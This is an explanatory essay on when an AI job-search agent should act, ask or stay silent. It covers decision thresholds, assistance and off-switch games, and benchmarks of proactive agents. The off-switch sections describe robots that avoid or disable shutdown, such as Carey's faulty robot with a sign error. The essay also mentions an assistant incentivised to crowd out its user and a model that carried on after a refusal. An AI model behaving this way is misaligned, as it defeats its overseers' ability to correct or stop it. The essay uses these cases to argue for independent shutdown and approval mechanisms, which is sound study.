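A shortlist leaves the decision to the nurse, but applications have deadlines and she is often on the ward. Suppose her agent finds a daytime post across town, and applications close tonight. It can apply in her name, ask her first, or do nothing. An application is hard to take back, because the new hospital might ring her present employer for a reference before she knows about the application.

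### The bar for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a simple rule for choosing whether to act, ask or do nothing. When a user opened an email, LookOut, a scheduling program from Microsoft Research, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it opened her calendar, asked whether she wanted it opened, or did nothing.

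There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. In the nurse's case, let doing nothing be worth 0. Let G be her gain if the agent sends an application she would have wanted, L her loss if it sends one she would not have wanted, and p the probability that she would want it. Acting is then worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L

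This is positive when p is greater than L/(L + G).

Suppose G is 10, and L is 40 because her employer may hear of the application. The bar is then 40/50, or 80%. An agent that is 70% sure should not apply, even though it is probably right, because applying would leave her 5 worse off on average.

### Asking first

Now suppose that a question takes time and attention worth 1 to the nurse, and that she always answers it correctly. The agent then sends only the applications she wants, so asking is worth 10p − 1. This is better than doing nothing when p is above 10%. Acting without asking saves her that time and attention but adds an expected loss of 40(1 − p), so it is better than asking only when p is above 97.5%.

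The agent should therefore ask at most levels of confidence. If it were 77% sure that the user disliked working nights, it would still ask her about a good night job, but if it were mistakenly 96% sure, it would not mention the job.

If she can undo the action, the agent has less reason to ask. Suppose the jobs site holds each application for a day, and she can withdraw it before the employer sees it. If this lowers L to 5, acting is better than asking above 80%. The table gives the average value of each option. The last row assumes that she checks less carefully and approves all the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones.

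| Option | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and she checks carefully | −0.5 | 4 | 8 | 8.9 |
| Act, L = 40 | −37.5 | −15 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Act, L = 5 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Ask, and she approves 30% of bad proposals, L = 40 | −11.9 | −2 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

An undo button helps only if she notices the mistake in time. If she misses one in five wrong applications and loses the full 40 on each of those, the average loss per wrong application is 12 instead of 5, and the threshold for acting without asking rises to about 92%.

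The agent can often separate the reversible part of a task from the rest. It could fill in the form, draft the covering letter and find a free afternoon for an interview, then ask before it sends anything. When a program is unsure, Horvitz recommends that it do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

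### Which question, and when?

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents pick the questions whose answers would change what they do. It turns each decision into an optimisation problem so a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best choice. It also includes facts that would change nothing, to see whether the agent wastes questions on them.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. They tested this on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method did at least as well as the best confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task, and its advantage was largest when questions demanded a lot of effort.

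How much harm a question does depends on what the nurse is doing. If interrupting her during a drug round does 6 units of harm, the agent should ask only when its confidence is between 60% and 85%. If the harm is above 8, asking is never the best option. This limit is GL/(G + L), where G is the benefit of acting correctly and L is the harm of acting wrongly, so it falls to about 3.3 if G is 10 and L is 5.

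The agent can also wait. Suppose it is 90% sure, asking a question subtracts 6 from the value of the outcome now but only 1 this evening, and there is a 10% chance that the post will have closed by then. Asking now is worth 3, and waiting is worth 7.2. Horvitz found that LookOut's users spent longer on longer emails, up to a limit, before they opened the calendar themselves. LookOut used this to delay its offer of help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey, who found that how well people do a task depends on when someone interrupts it.

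An agent can interrupt its user less by saving up questions and asking them together. Suppose a question asked alone places a burden of 1 unit on the nurse, 0.8 from the interruption and 0.2 from the reading. Asking five questions together reduces the total burden from 5 units to 1.8, or 0.36 per question. But a long list may make her less careful. If the agent is 50% confident in each proposal, approving just 3.2 percentage points more of the bad ones would cancel out the reduction of 0.64 per question.

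### When she approves without reading

Careless approval changes the rule more than any of these costs does. In the table's last row, asking at 50% confidence is worth −2 instead of 4, because half the proposals are bad and she approves 30% of those. The agent should ask only when its confidence is above 59%, compared with 10% when she was careful. The threshold for acting without asking falls only slightly, from 97.5% to 96.4%. The agent should therefore respond to a careless user mainly by dropping its weaker proposals, and it has little reason to act alone more often.

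The number of questions affects how carefully the nurse reads them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire, so an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks less. Suppose, using the nurse's figures, that every proposal has a 50% chance of being good and that each extra question per week raises the share of bad proposals she approves by 2 percentage points. Five questions a week then gain her 10 in total, ten gain her nothing, and twenty lose her 80. These numbers are invented, but studies of real users suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

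An agent can look for signs that its user has stopped checking its proposals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether she disagrees less often over time, and whether she still asks for more information when the stakes rise. If the nurse has approved forty proposals in a row, each within two seconds, the agent should treat her next approval as weak evidence.

The value of asking also depends on what the agent does if she doesn't answer. Suppose she reads 70% of the agent's messages and checks those carefully. If the agent writes, "I'll apply at six unless you object," 30% of the bad applications go out, as in the last row of the table. If it treats silence as refusal, she loses 30% of the good ones. At 50% confidence, treating silence as refusal is worth 2.5, and treating it as consent is worth −2. Treating silence as consent is better only above 80% confidence,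 the original bar for acting, because when she doesn't read the message, the agent still has to choose between applying and doing nothing.

### Rules set in advance

The nurse can settle some decisions in advance. She might forbid any contact with her current employer, allow drafts, and require the agent to ask before it sends anything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with similar rules, which first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and refers the rest to the user. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

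Such rules can spare the user many questions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission 84% less often when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. If someone has set the sandbox's boundary correctly, it makes L small, so few actions are worth a question. The same paper describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The nurse could give a single approval to "apply to these three wards, but don't name a referee".

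Rules written in advance can be too broad. "You may message recruiters" covers both asking about the pay band and accepting an interview. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than people who decided case by case, mostly because they approved those actions when their rules referred the decision back to them.

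The nurse could also choose how sure the agent must be before it acts, as LookOut's users could. But if she tells it to act only when it is 95% sure, she implies that a wrong application is 19 times as bad as a right one is good. She may not have meant that, so the agent could tell her the ratio and ask whether she agrees.

### Assistance games

So far the designer has told the agent to weigh the nurse's gains and losses. Researchers have also asked whether an agent built to serve someone whose wishes it doesn't fully know would have its own reason to ask and to accept correction.

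Their standard model is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and co-authors introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give the definition. A human and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for the goal, which only the human knows. Both try to maximise the expected total

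E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For the nurse, θ is what she wants from her working life. Her actions include deleting an advertisement or answering a question, and the agent's include searching, asking and applying. The agent doesn't need to be programmed to ask, because it will do so whenever the answer would raise the expected total reward by more than asking lowers it. Because its reward depends on θ, it gains nothing by tricking her into approving a bad job, although an agent trained to maximise her approval would gain from doing so.

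In an assistance game, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the nurse knows that the agent is learning from her, so she might open one night-shift listing just to show that she would consider nights.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

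Assume that she knows U and chooses rationally, so she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Acting at once is worth E[U], the robot's average estimate, and switching itself off is worth 0.
2. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human stops every action that would harm her.
3. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is at least as good as either alternative.

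Waiting is strictly better than the robot's other options if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)]. For the nurse's application, that is the smaller of 10p and 40(1 − p). This advantage is largest at p = 80%, where it equals 8, which is why asking was never worthwhile if it lowered the payoff by more than 8. The off-switch game is therefore a case of the earlier rule in which asking doesn't lower the payoff and the person checking never makes a mistake.

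The advantage of waiting shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. If it is certain and thinks the human might make a mistake, it prefers not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

They also consider an adult who makes mistakes in line with Boltzmann rationality. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β now means more mistakes, not fewer. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

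σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions follow her interest closely. The second is the expected loss if she overruled the robot equally often but at random.

Under this model, the nurse makes fewer mistakes than under the 30% assumption. With β = 10, she would approve fewer than 2% of applications worth −40 to her, though she would reject 27% of those worth 10. A tired person who taps "approve" by habit would instead err mostly by approving bad applications, which can do serious harm. If the nurse approves 30% of bad applications and rejects 10% of good ones, an agent that is more than 97% sure an application is good would, by its own estimate, serve her better by acting without asking,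 even if asking had no other drawback.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the agent very unsure of everything, but then it can't tell which jobs to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess doubt does more harm when the robot has more options, as a job-search agent with a thousand vacancies would.

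Their proof also assumes that the human knows U. The nurse sees a short request, while the agent may have read the full rota and forty staff reviews. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot has private information and sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the robot defer less. In the original game, the human is also the only source of information about U, whereas an agent with access to the nurse's email has another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

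### When does inference beat obedience?

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets her give orders and examines whether a robot should follow them. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her preferences from all her orders and takes the action that best fits the estimate.

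If the human is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on its own estimate of her preferences does better than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is right. Suppose a nurse picks the better of two jobs 73% of the time. An obedient agent will also be right 73% of the time, however long it works for her. An agent that has seen hundreds of her choices can average out her mistakes and pick the better job almost every time, but to benefit from what it has learned, it must sometimes disobey her. The more erratic her choices are, the more it can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences.

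The result can reverse when the robot's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In their simulations, a robot that didn't know about some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Suppose an agent compares three jobs for its user by pay, hours and commute, and one job is exactly halfway between the other two on each feature. No weighting of those features makes the middle job better than both of the others. If the user tells the agent to apply for it, the agent will conclude that she has made a mistake, when she actually wants the job because her sister works there, which the agent's model doesn't include.

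Unnecessary features did much less harm than missing ones. With them, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the purely obedient one. A designer who is unsure whether the nurse cares about the hospital canteen, for example, should therefore include it as a feature.

Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. The robot obeys every order at first and checks whether its model could explain each one by some set of preferences. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved results when the model was missing features and didn't worsen them in the long run when it wasn't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

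### Errors the agent cannot see

The trial period works only if the agent describes events accurately. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines an agent that confuses two actions. The nurse's agent, for example, might record both "apply to this ward" and "apply to every ward in the group" as "apply". It would predict her orders perfectly during the trial. Afterwards, each time it applied, it would send her details to every ward in the group, including the one where she works.

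Carey's main examples concern the off switch. In the simplest one, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows which value applies and can tell the robot. But one robot in ten has a sign error and counts the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which outweighs her possible gains in the rest. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that shutting down would be a loss.

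The earlier theorems are still true, but they assume that the robot may be uncertain about the human's goal and is not mistaken about it. They therefore don't cover the case in which a person most needs an off switch, when the robot's beliefs about the goal are wrong.

If the robot must shut down when ordered, whatever it believes, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it will. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown can also fail. If the reward is too large, sound robots shut down too. If it only offsets what the robot expects to lose, the robot will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system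 is wrong.

The equivalent for the nurse's agent is an approval step that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. Meta's Sentinel, which controls what Muse may send, is independent in this way. But the approval step must cover every way the agent can send an application. If it covers emails but not web forms, an agent with a faulty goal has a reason to apply through a form.

Requiring the agent to ask can also make the user worse off. When the agent is rightly 99% sure, asking a careful nurse leaves her 0.6 worse off than acting would. When its estimate is 99% but it is right only 90% of the time, asking leaves her 3 better off. The approval step therefore benefits her on average if more than one in six of the agent's 99% estimates should have been 90%. Carey's examples show that such errors can defeat a system that relies on its own doubt, but they don't show how common the errors are.

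### A goal the user cannot correct

Even an agent with the right list of goals can be hard to correct if it reads the user's behaviour too literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a game in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks.

The same game can be played with trial shifts. The nurse books one shift at a new hospital, and then the agent books another. She wants two day shifts, but the agent gives that only a 20% probability and gives 80% to her wanting one day and one night. If she books a day shift, the agent's belief that she wants two days rises to 33%, because someone who wanted two days would certainly book a day, while someone who wanted one of each would be equally likely to book either. That is still below half, so the agent books a night shift. If she books a night shift, the agent books a day shift. She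 gets one of each whatever she books, and this happens whenever the agent's initial belief in her real goal is below a third.

The agent can correct this by treating her choice as a message. If she had wanted one day shift and one night shift, she could have made that clear by booking the night shift, so booking a day shift must mean she wants two day shifts. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling.

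They tested it only on their block-building example. A real nurse may not know the convention, and if she wants one of each and books the day first, the agent will misjudge what she wants. She can also just say what she wants, but the example is a warning for products that learn mainly from clicks and bookings, because users can't express some corrections that way.

### From small games to working assistants

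For years researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals, because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their game, set in the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help.

A standard learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues note that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. A job-hunting agent rewarded for each application it sends might have the same incentive.

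AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict what house the person is building and their next moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

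This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while unsure of the goal. But the players had a finished plan in front of them, and anyone could remove a wrong block. The nurse has no such plan, and her agent can't take back a call to her employer.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way, with messages as the moves and another model playing the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is a step in that direction. Its agent decides when to ask by having a language model simulate how a user with each possible intention would respond. This depends on how well the simulation matches the real user, and digital twins of real people often drift towards the average person. If most simulated nurses are happy for the agent to send a job application, it will put a low value on asking a nurse whose manager must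 not find out about the application.

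## How well do current agents find and secure opportunities?

To get the nurse a better job, an agent has to notice that a vacancy matters to her, mention it at a good moment, and handle the application and pay negotiation well. Researchers have tested these abilities in two kinds of experiment. In one, an agent follows a person's messages, apps or conversation and offers help without being asked. In the other, agents buy, sell and bargain for people. Most of these experiments involve smaller matters than a job, such as a lunch order, a meeting or a used snowboard.

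### Predicting the next task

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models could offer help before a user asked for it, such as offering to schedule a meeting suggested in an email. They recorded people's typing, clipboard contents and browsing during coding, writing and everyday tasks, and used the recordings to produce 233 test events. After each event, a model either proposed a task or stayed silent. The full benchmark, ProactiveBench, also contains 6,790 invented events for training models.

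The best model was Qwen2-7B, a small model that the researchers had trained on the invented events. It reached an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's offers that were right) with recall (the share of real needs that it caught), and it is low if either is low. The same training raised another small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 55.06% to 66.25%, so models could learn part of this skill from examples.

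*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict what people would want to do next on their phones. Ninety people let a phone manufacturer log their activity for two months in 2024, and typed a short statement of what they were trying to do when they switched apps. The models had to predict a person's next intention from their previous 50, a profile of their habits and the time of day. The best model chose the right one of about 120 categories 54.2% of the time, compared with 34.5% for GPT-4o without special training. The predicted descriptions were only loosely similar in meaning to what people had typed, with a best score of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. All the models tested are old by now, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones could do with the same records.

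Even a perfect prediction of the nurse's next action would be of limited use to her. Her agent might correctly predict that she will open a jobs site at seven tomorrow and scroll for twenty minutes, but the prediction would not show whether the scrolling does her any good.

It is often more useful to predict a person's follow-up question. In an example from *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a 23-year-old with her first pay cheque asks how much her employer will add to her retirement savings. Her next question will probably be how to enrol. Hu and colleagues built an agent that uses the idle time between messages to predict such needs, look up the answers, and decide whether to mention them at once, save them for a later reply or just store them.

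Researchers tested a proactive agent on ProActEval, a set of 200 invented scenarios in which a language model played the user. The agent anticipated 703 of the 1,572 needs that the researchers had marked as predictable, while an agent that followed the 2024 design by Lu and colleagues anticipated 32. The proactive agent took an average of 6.9 turns of conversation to cover everything the user had to know, compared with 8.1 for an assistant that only answered questions. The share of unsupported claims in its answers also fell from 13.2% to 9.5%.

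Most of the gain came from the predictions. When the agent searched in its idle time without first predicting what the user would need, conversations still took 8.0 turns, although each scenario used about 70,000 extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Increasing the search budget from 4 to 16 raised the share of needs anticipated from 25% to 43%, but the number of questions the user still had to ask didn't fall steadily. Hu and colleagues warn that these results come from a closed, synthetic world and don't guarantee similar gains in real use.

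### After the request is finished

An agent with a standing mandate has to be useful when its user is not asking for anything. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in 198 conversations. In one, a user signs off after preparing for an event and mentions that she will load her hatchback after work the next day. One assistant wishes her a safe drive, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord go in last and come out first.

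The conversations contain 624 points at which the user has implied a need without stating it. Early on, the model has to draw a conclusion from a single detail, and in the middle it has to combine several. At the end, after the user has said the task is done, it has to offer something that builds on an earlier detail. A general offer of further help always fails.

Models did much worse on the final points than on the early ones. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.5, passed 37.2% of the final points, and 14 passed fewer than 20%. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest score on the early points, 72.9%, but passed only 17.0% of the final ones. Performance on the final points was also only loosely related to general ability. Its correlation with six standard benchmarks averaged 0.51, while the benchmarks' correlation with each other averaged 0.83.

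Harfi and colleagues suggest that the models differ partly in what they tend to do after finishing a task, not only in what they are able to do. If so, a developer could use instructions to make the nurse's agent more forthcoming without waiting for a stronger model. When the researchers showed a model their scoring criteria before it replied, human raters preferred its new replies to its usual ones in 80% of the 144 comparisons in which they had a preference. But the raters were judging replies to an invented person, and nobody had to act on them.

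### What the user leaves unsaid

Even when users make a request, they rarely mention everything that matters. *π-Bench* (2026) measures how much of the rest an agent can work out. Its 100 tasks belong to five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, and each task begins with a short, incomplete request. Together, the requests leave out 524 requirements, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session. An agent gets credit for meeting a requirement unprompted or asking about it before the user has to bring it up. The benchmark scores this proactivity separately from the completeness of the finished work.

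GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score of the nine models, 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score, 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, because its users had to spell out much of what they wanted. The gap between the two scores was widest when the task was to prepare a legal matter for a colleague to take over. Agents could draft the document, averaging 84.1% for completeness, but they overlooked missing material and follow-up work, averaging 38.1% for proactivity.

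Memory helped most with the unstated requirements. For tasks that depended on earlier sessions, the researchers removed those sessions and tested three models again. Proactivity fell by 9.5 percentage points on average. Completeness fell by only 2.5, because the simulated user eventually supplied the missing information. Similarly, an agent without memory might still write the nurse a good application, but only after she had reminded it again not to name her manager as a referee.

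Agents on phones also have trouble with vague instructions. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 192 tasks on a simulated Android phone. In 86 of these, the instruction was vague, such as a request to order lunch. The agent could read a log of the user's past actions and ask a simulated user questions, but it couldn't see the profile that listed her preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall at 60.4%, completed 94.4% of the easier tasks with full instructions and 44.2% of the vague ones.

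Chen and colleagues traced two-thirds of that model's failures on the vague tasks to too little clarification, just over a quarter to satisfying only some of the user's preferences, and 4% to trouble operating the phone. The model asked 0.4 questions per task on average, which fits the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that agents seldom ask about preferences they will need later. But asking more questions was not enough by itself, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and completed fewer of these tasks.

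### When to speak and when to stay silent

Chen and colleagues' benchmark also includes 64 tasks with no instruction. The agent sees the time, the place, the screen and the log, and has to act, ask or do nothing. The right decision can depend on the user's habits. When a user arrives at the office, for example, the agent should order her coffee if that is her routine and do nothing if it isn't.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 84.4% of the easier half of these tasks and 53.1% of the harder half. Of its roughly 20 failures, 12 were interventions it should not have made, and 4 were cases where it should have acted but did nothing. Three came from trouble with the phone, and in one it carried on after the user had refused. Other models erred in the opposite direction. Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases where action was needed.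 The nurse would find Claude a nuisance, but might take months to realise that Qwen had let good vacancies close.

An approval step makes an unwanted idea less harmful. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can only read and make proposals until the user accepts one. Its benchmark, Pare-Bench, has 143 tasks that involve messages, calendars, shopping lists and similar apps. In one, a user has a half-finished shopping list and her flatmate writes that they are out of soap, so the agent should offer to add soap.

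The best two of the seven models had nearly the same success rate, 42.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 42.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but Claude interrupted the user less often. It made proposals in 12.8% of its turns, compared with 19.1% for Gemini, and the simulated user accepted 78.2% of them, compared with 67.1% for Gemini. GPT-5 made proposals most often, in 28.1% of its turns. A low proposal rate is only an advantage if the proposals are good. Gemma 3 4B made proposals almost as rarely as Claude, but the user accepted only 17.6% of them.

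Some proposals came too early because the agent could read a whole email as soon as it arrived, while the user saw only a shortened notification. The simulated user initially ignored 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 23.4% of GPT-5's and went to look for more information. Nathani and colleagues argue that the user would have been more likely to accept directly if the agent had waited until she had read the email. The nurse's agent could make the same mistake by asking, "Shall I accept the interview?" before she has seen the invitation.

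The results also varied from run to run. Over four attempts at each task, Claude succeeded at least once on 60.8% of the tasks and every time on 18.2%, so on about 43% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. This inconsistency matters because the nurse's agent may get only one chance to answer a recruiter.

### Who decided what the user needed?

To score an agent's initiative, someone has to decide what the user needed. The table shows who made that decision in each of these tests, and whether an agent could earn credit for not acting.

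| Test | Size | Best result | Who decided what the user needed | Credit for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 233 test events | F1 of 66.47% | Annotators, by majority vote | Yes, silence is correct when nobody needs help |
| Yan and colleagues | Phone logs of 90 people | 54.2% for the category of the next intention | The users, who stated their intentions | No, the model always makes a prediction |
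| Hu and colleagues | 200 scenarios | 703 of 1,572 predictable needs | The scenario writers, with help from a language model | No, no measure counts unwanted offers |
| Harfi and colleagues | 624 points, 16 models | 37.2% after the task is finished | GPT-5.4, which planned each conversation | No, each point requires a contribution |
| *π-Bench* | 100 tasks, 9 models | 67.0% for proactivity | Experts, drawing on their own work | No, needless questions don't lower the score |
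| Chen and colleagues | 192 tasks, 11 models | 60.4% overall | Written profiles of four users | Yes, for silence and for stopping after a refusal |
| Nathani and colleagues | 143 tasks, 7 models | 42.1% | A scenario-writing model, with checks by the researchers | Partly, a separate measure favours fewer proposals |

Only two of the seven tests give an agent full credit for correctly doing nothing. A developer who trained an agent to do well on the other five might produce one that always suggests something. This would be a serious fault in an agent working for a nurse who receives 95 vacancies, most of which should never reach her.

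A language model played the user in five of the tests. Lu and colleagues used human annotators, who judged whether somebody else would want help. In Yan and colleagues' study, ninety real phone owners described their own aims, but the test checked whether a model could predict those aims, not whether the owners would have welcomed a suggestion.

Simulated users let researchers repeat a test thousands of times, but a badly chosen one can approve far too many offers. When Lu and colleagues looked for a model to stand in for their annotators, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about every good offer, but it also approved every false detection, an offer made when the annotators saw no need for help. They had to train a smaller model on the annotators' decisions to get a judge that could distinguish the two. An agent trained on GPT-4o's judgments would not have been penalized for offering unneeded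 help.

Later researchers have taken precautions. Nathani and colleagues told their simulated user to be strict and to reject vague proposals, and the agents' ranking stayed the same when a different model played the user. Chen and colleagues compared their automatic scores with four experts' ratings of 26 attempts, and chose the scoring method that came closer to the experts. In *π-Bench*, GPT-5.4 played the user, graded part of the work and had the highest proactivity score. Experts and other models audited the grading and disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements they checked, so biased grading probably doesn't explain much of its lead. The audits don't show whether real professionals would have reacted as GPT-5.4 did when it played them. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user never gets tired, and that real people differ in how readily they trust an agent.

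Most of these tests also end too soon for a bad decision to have consequences. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces *Proactivity-Gym*, which has ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days. Later events depend on what the agent and the user did earlier, and some apparent opportunities have already lapsed or resolved themselves, so the agent should leave them alone. This is closer to a standing mandate, under which an interview the agent books on Monday might clash with a shift the nurse agrees to on Wednesday. But a week is still short for judging a job, and the user is again simulated.

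These scores will also soon be out of date. The newest model in the seven tests is GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra. Current products may well do better on all of these tasks, but using a stronger model wouldn't change who decided what the user needed in these tests.

### Trading for other people

In December 2025, Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long market in which its agents traded real goods for employees at its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed people about which belongings they might sell and what they might like to buy. Each person's agent then received $100 to spend, wrote listings and negotiated with the other agents. The agents made 186 deals, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them, including a snowboard and a plastic bag full of ping-pong balls.

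This shows that agents can take a simple trade from an interview to an agreed price without human intervention. However, the conditions were favourable, because the buyers were spending money they had been given and trading with colleagues they would see again. Strangers have more reason to cheat, and an agent can do more damage when it handles a person's own savings.

Anthropic also compared stronger and weaker agents. *Anthropic’s AI‑Powered Marketplace*, a summary by AI Insight Log, reports that the experiment had 69 participants and that items sold by Opus, the stronger model, fetched about $4 more than items sold by Haiku. Another summary, *Anthropic's AI Agents Close 186 Real Deals for $4K+*, reports that one market was real and three more tested variations. It puts the total value of the 186 deals at over $4,000, or about $22 each, so $4 is nearly a fifth of the average price. Both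 are second-hand accounts of an experiment in a single office, and the exact price difference may not hold elsewhere.

According to both summaries, people often failed to notice that a weaker agent had got them a worse deal. Someone who sells a lamp for $18 doesn't find out that a buyer would have paid $22 if her agent had bargained harder. Similarly, the nurse might be delighted with a 3% rise her agent negotiated with a new employer and never learn that another agent would have got her 5%. Her satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of how well her agent represented her.

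It is easier to judge how well an agent did in a market where the best available deal is known. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents for customers and agents for businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Because the customers and businesses are synthetic, researchers can measure how much the customers gain and compare this with what ideal agents would have achieved. They can also test whether sellers can manipulate the buyers' agents. No such comparison was available for Anthropic's employees, but their wishes were real, whereas the researchers specified what the synthetic customers wanted.

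Price is also a narrow measure of success. When Opus gets a seller $4 more, the buyer pays $4 more, so the two together are no better off. Both are better off if the snowboard goes from someone who never uses it to someone who will. Judged by price alone, a negotiator who gets a buyer an excellent deal succeeds even if the buyer never uses the snowboard.

### A test of judgement

All these experiments start from a goal that somebody has already set, such as the user's usual coffee, her next question, a requirement she forgot to mention or a good price for her lamp. They don't check whether the goal was good for the user, so an agent could excel at every test so far and still harm the nurse. It could predict that she will look at well-paid night jobs on the day her rent is due, ask sensible questions about the application, and negotiate the 20% rise up to 23%, and she could still end up sleeping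 badly for a year in a city where she knows nobody.

Researchers could test judgement more directly by asking people, months later, whether they are glad of what the agent did. A study might recruit people who want a better job and have each write a mandate in their own words. A randomly chosen half would get the agent at once, and the other half would search as they normally do for a year before getting it. Without this comparison, researchers would credit the agent with changes that would have happened anyway, since many people who change jobs on their own are also glad they did.

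Before each proposal, the agent would record why it thought the job would be good for the user, and how likely she was to be glad of it six months after taking it. Interviewers who didn't know which group she was in would contact her after one week, six months and a year. They would ask whether she would make the same decision again, knowing what she knows now, and collect facts such as her pay, her hours, how well she sleeps and whether she is still in the job.

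The study would have to be large, because most people don't change jobs in a given year. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16/d²

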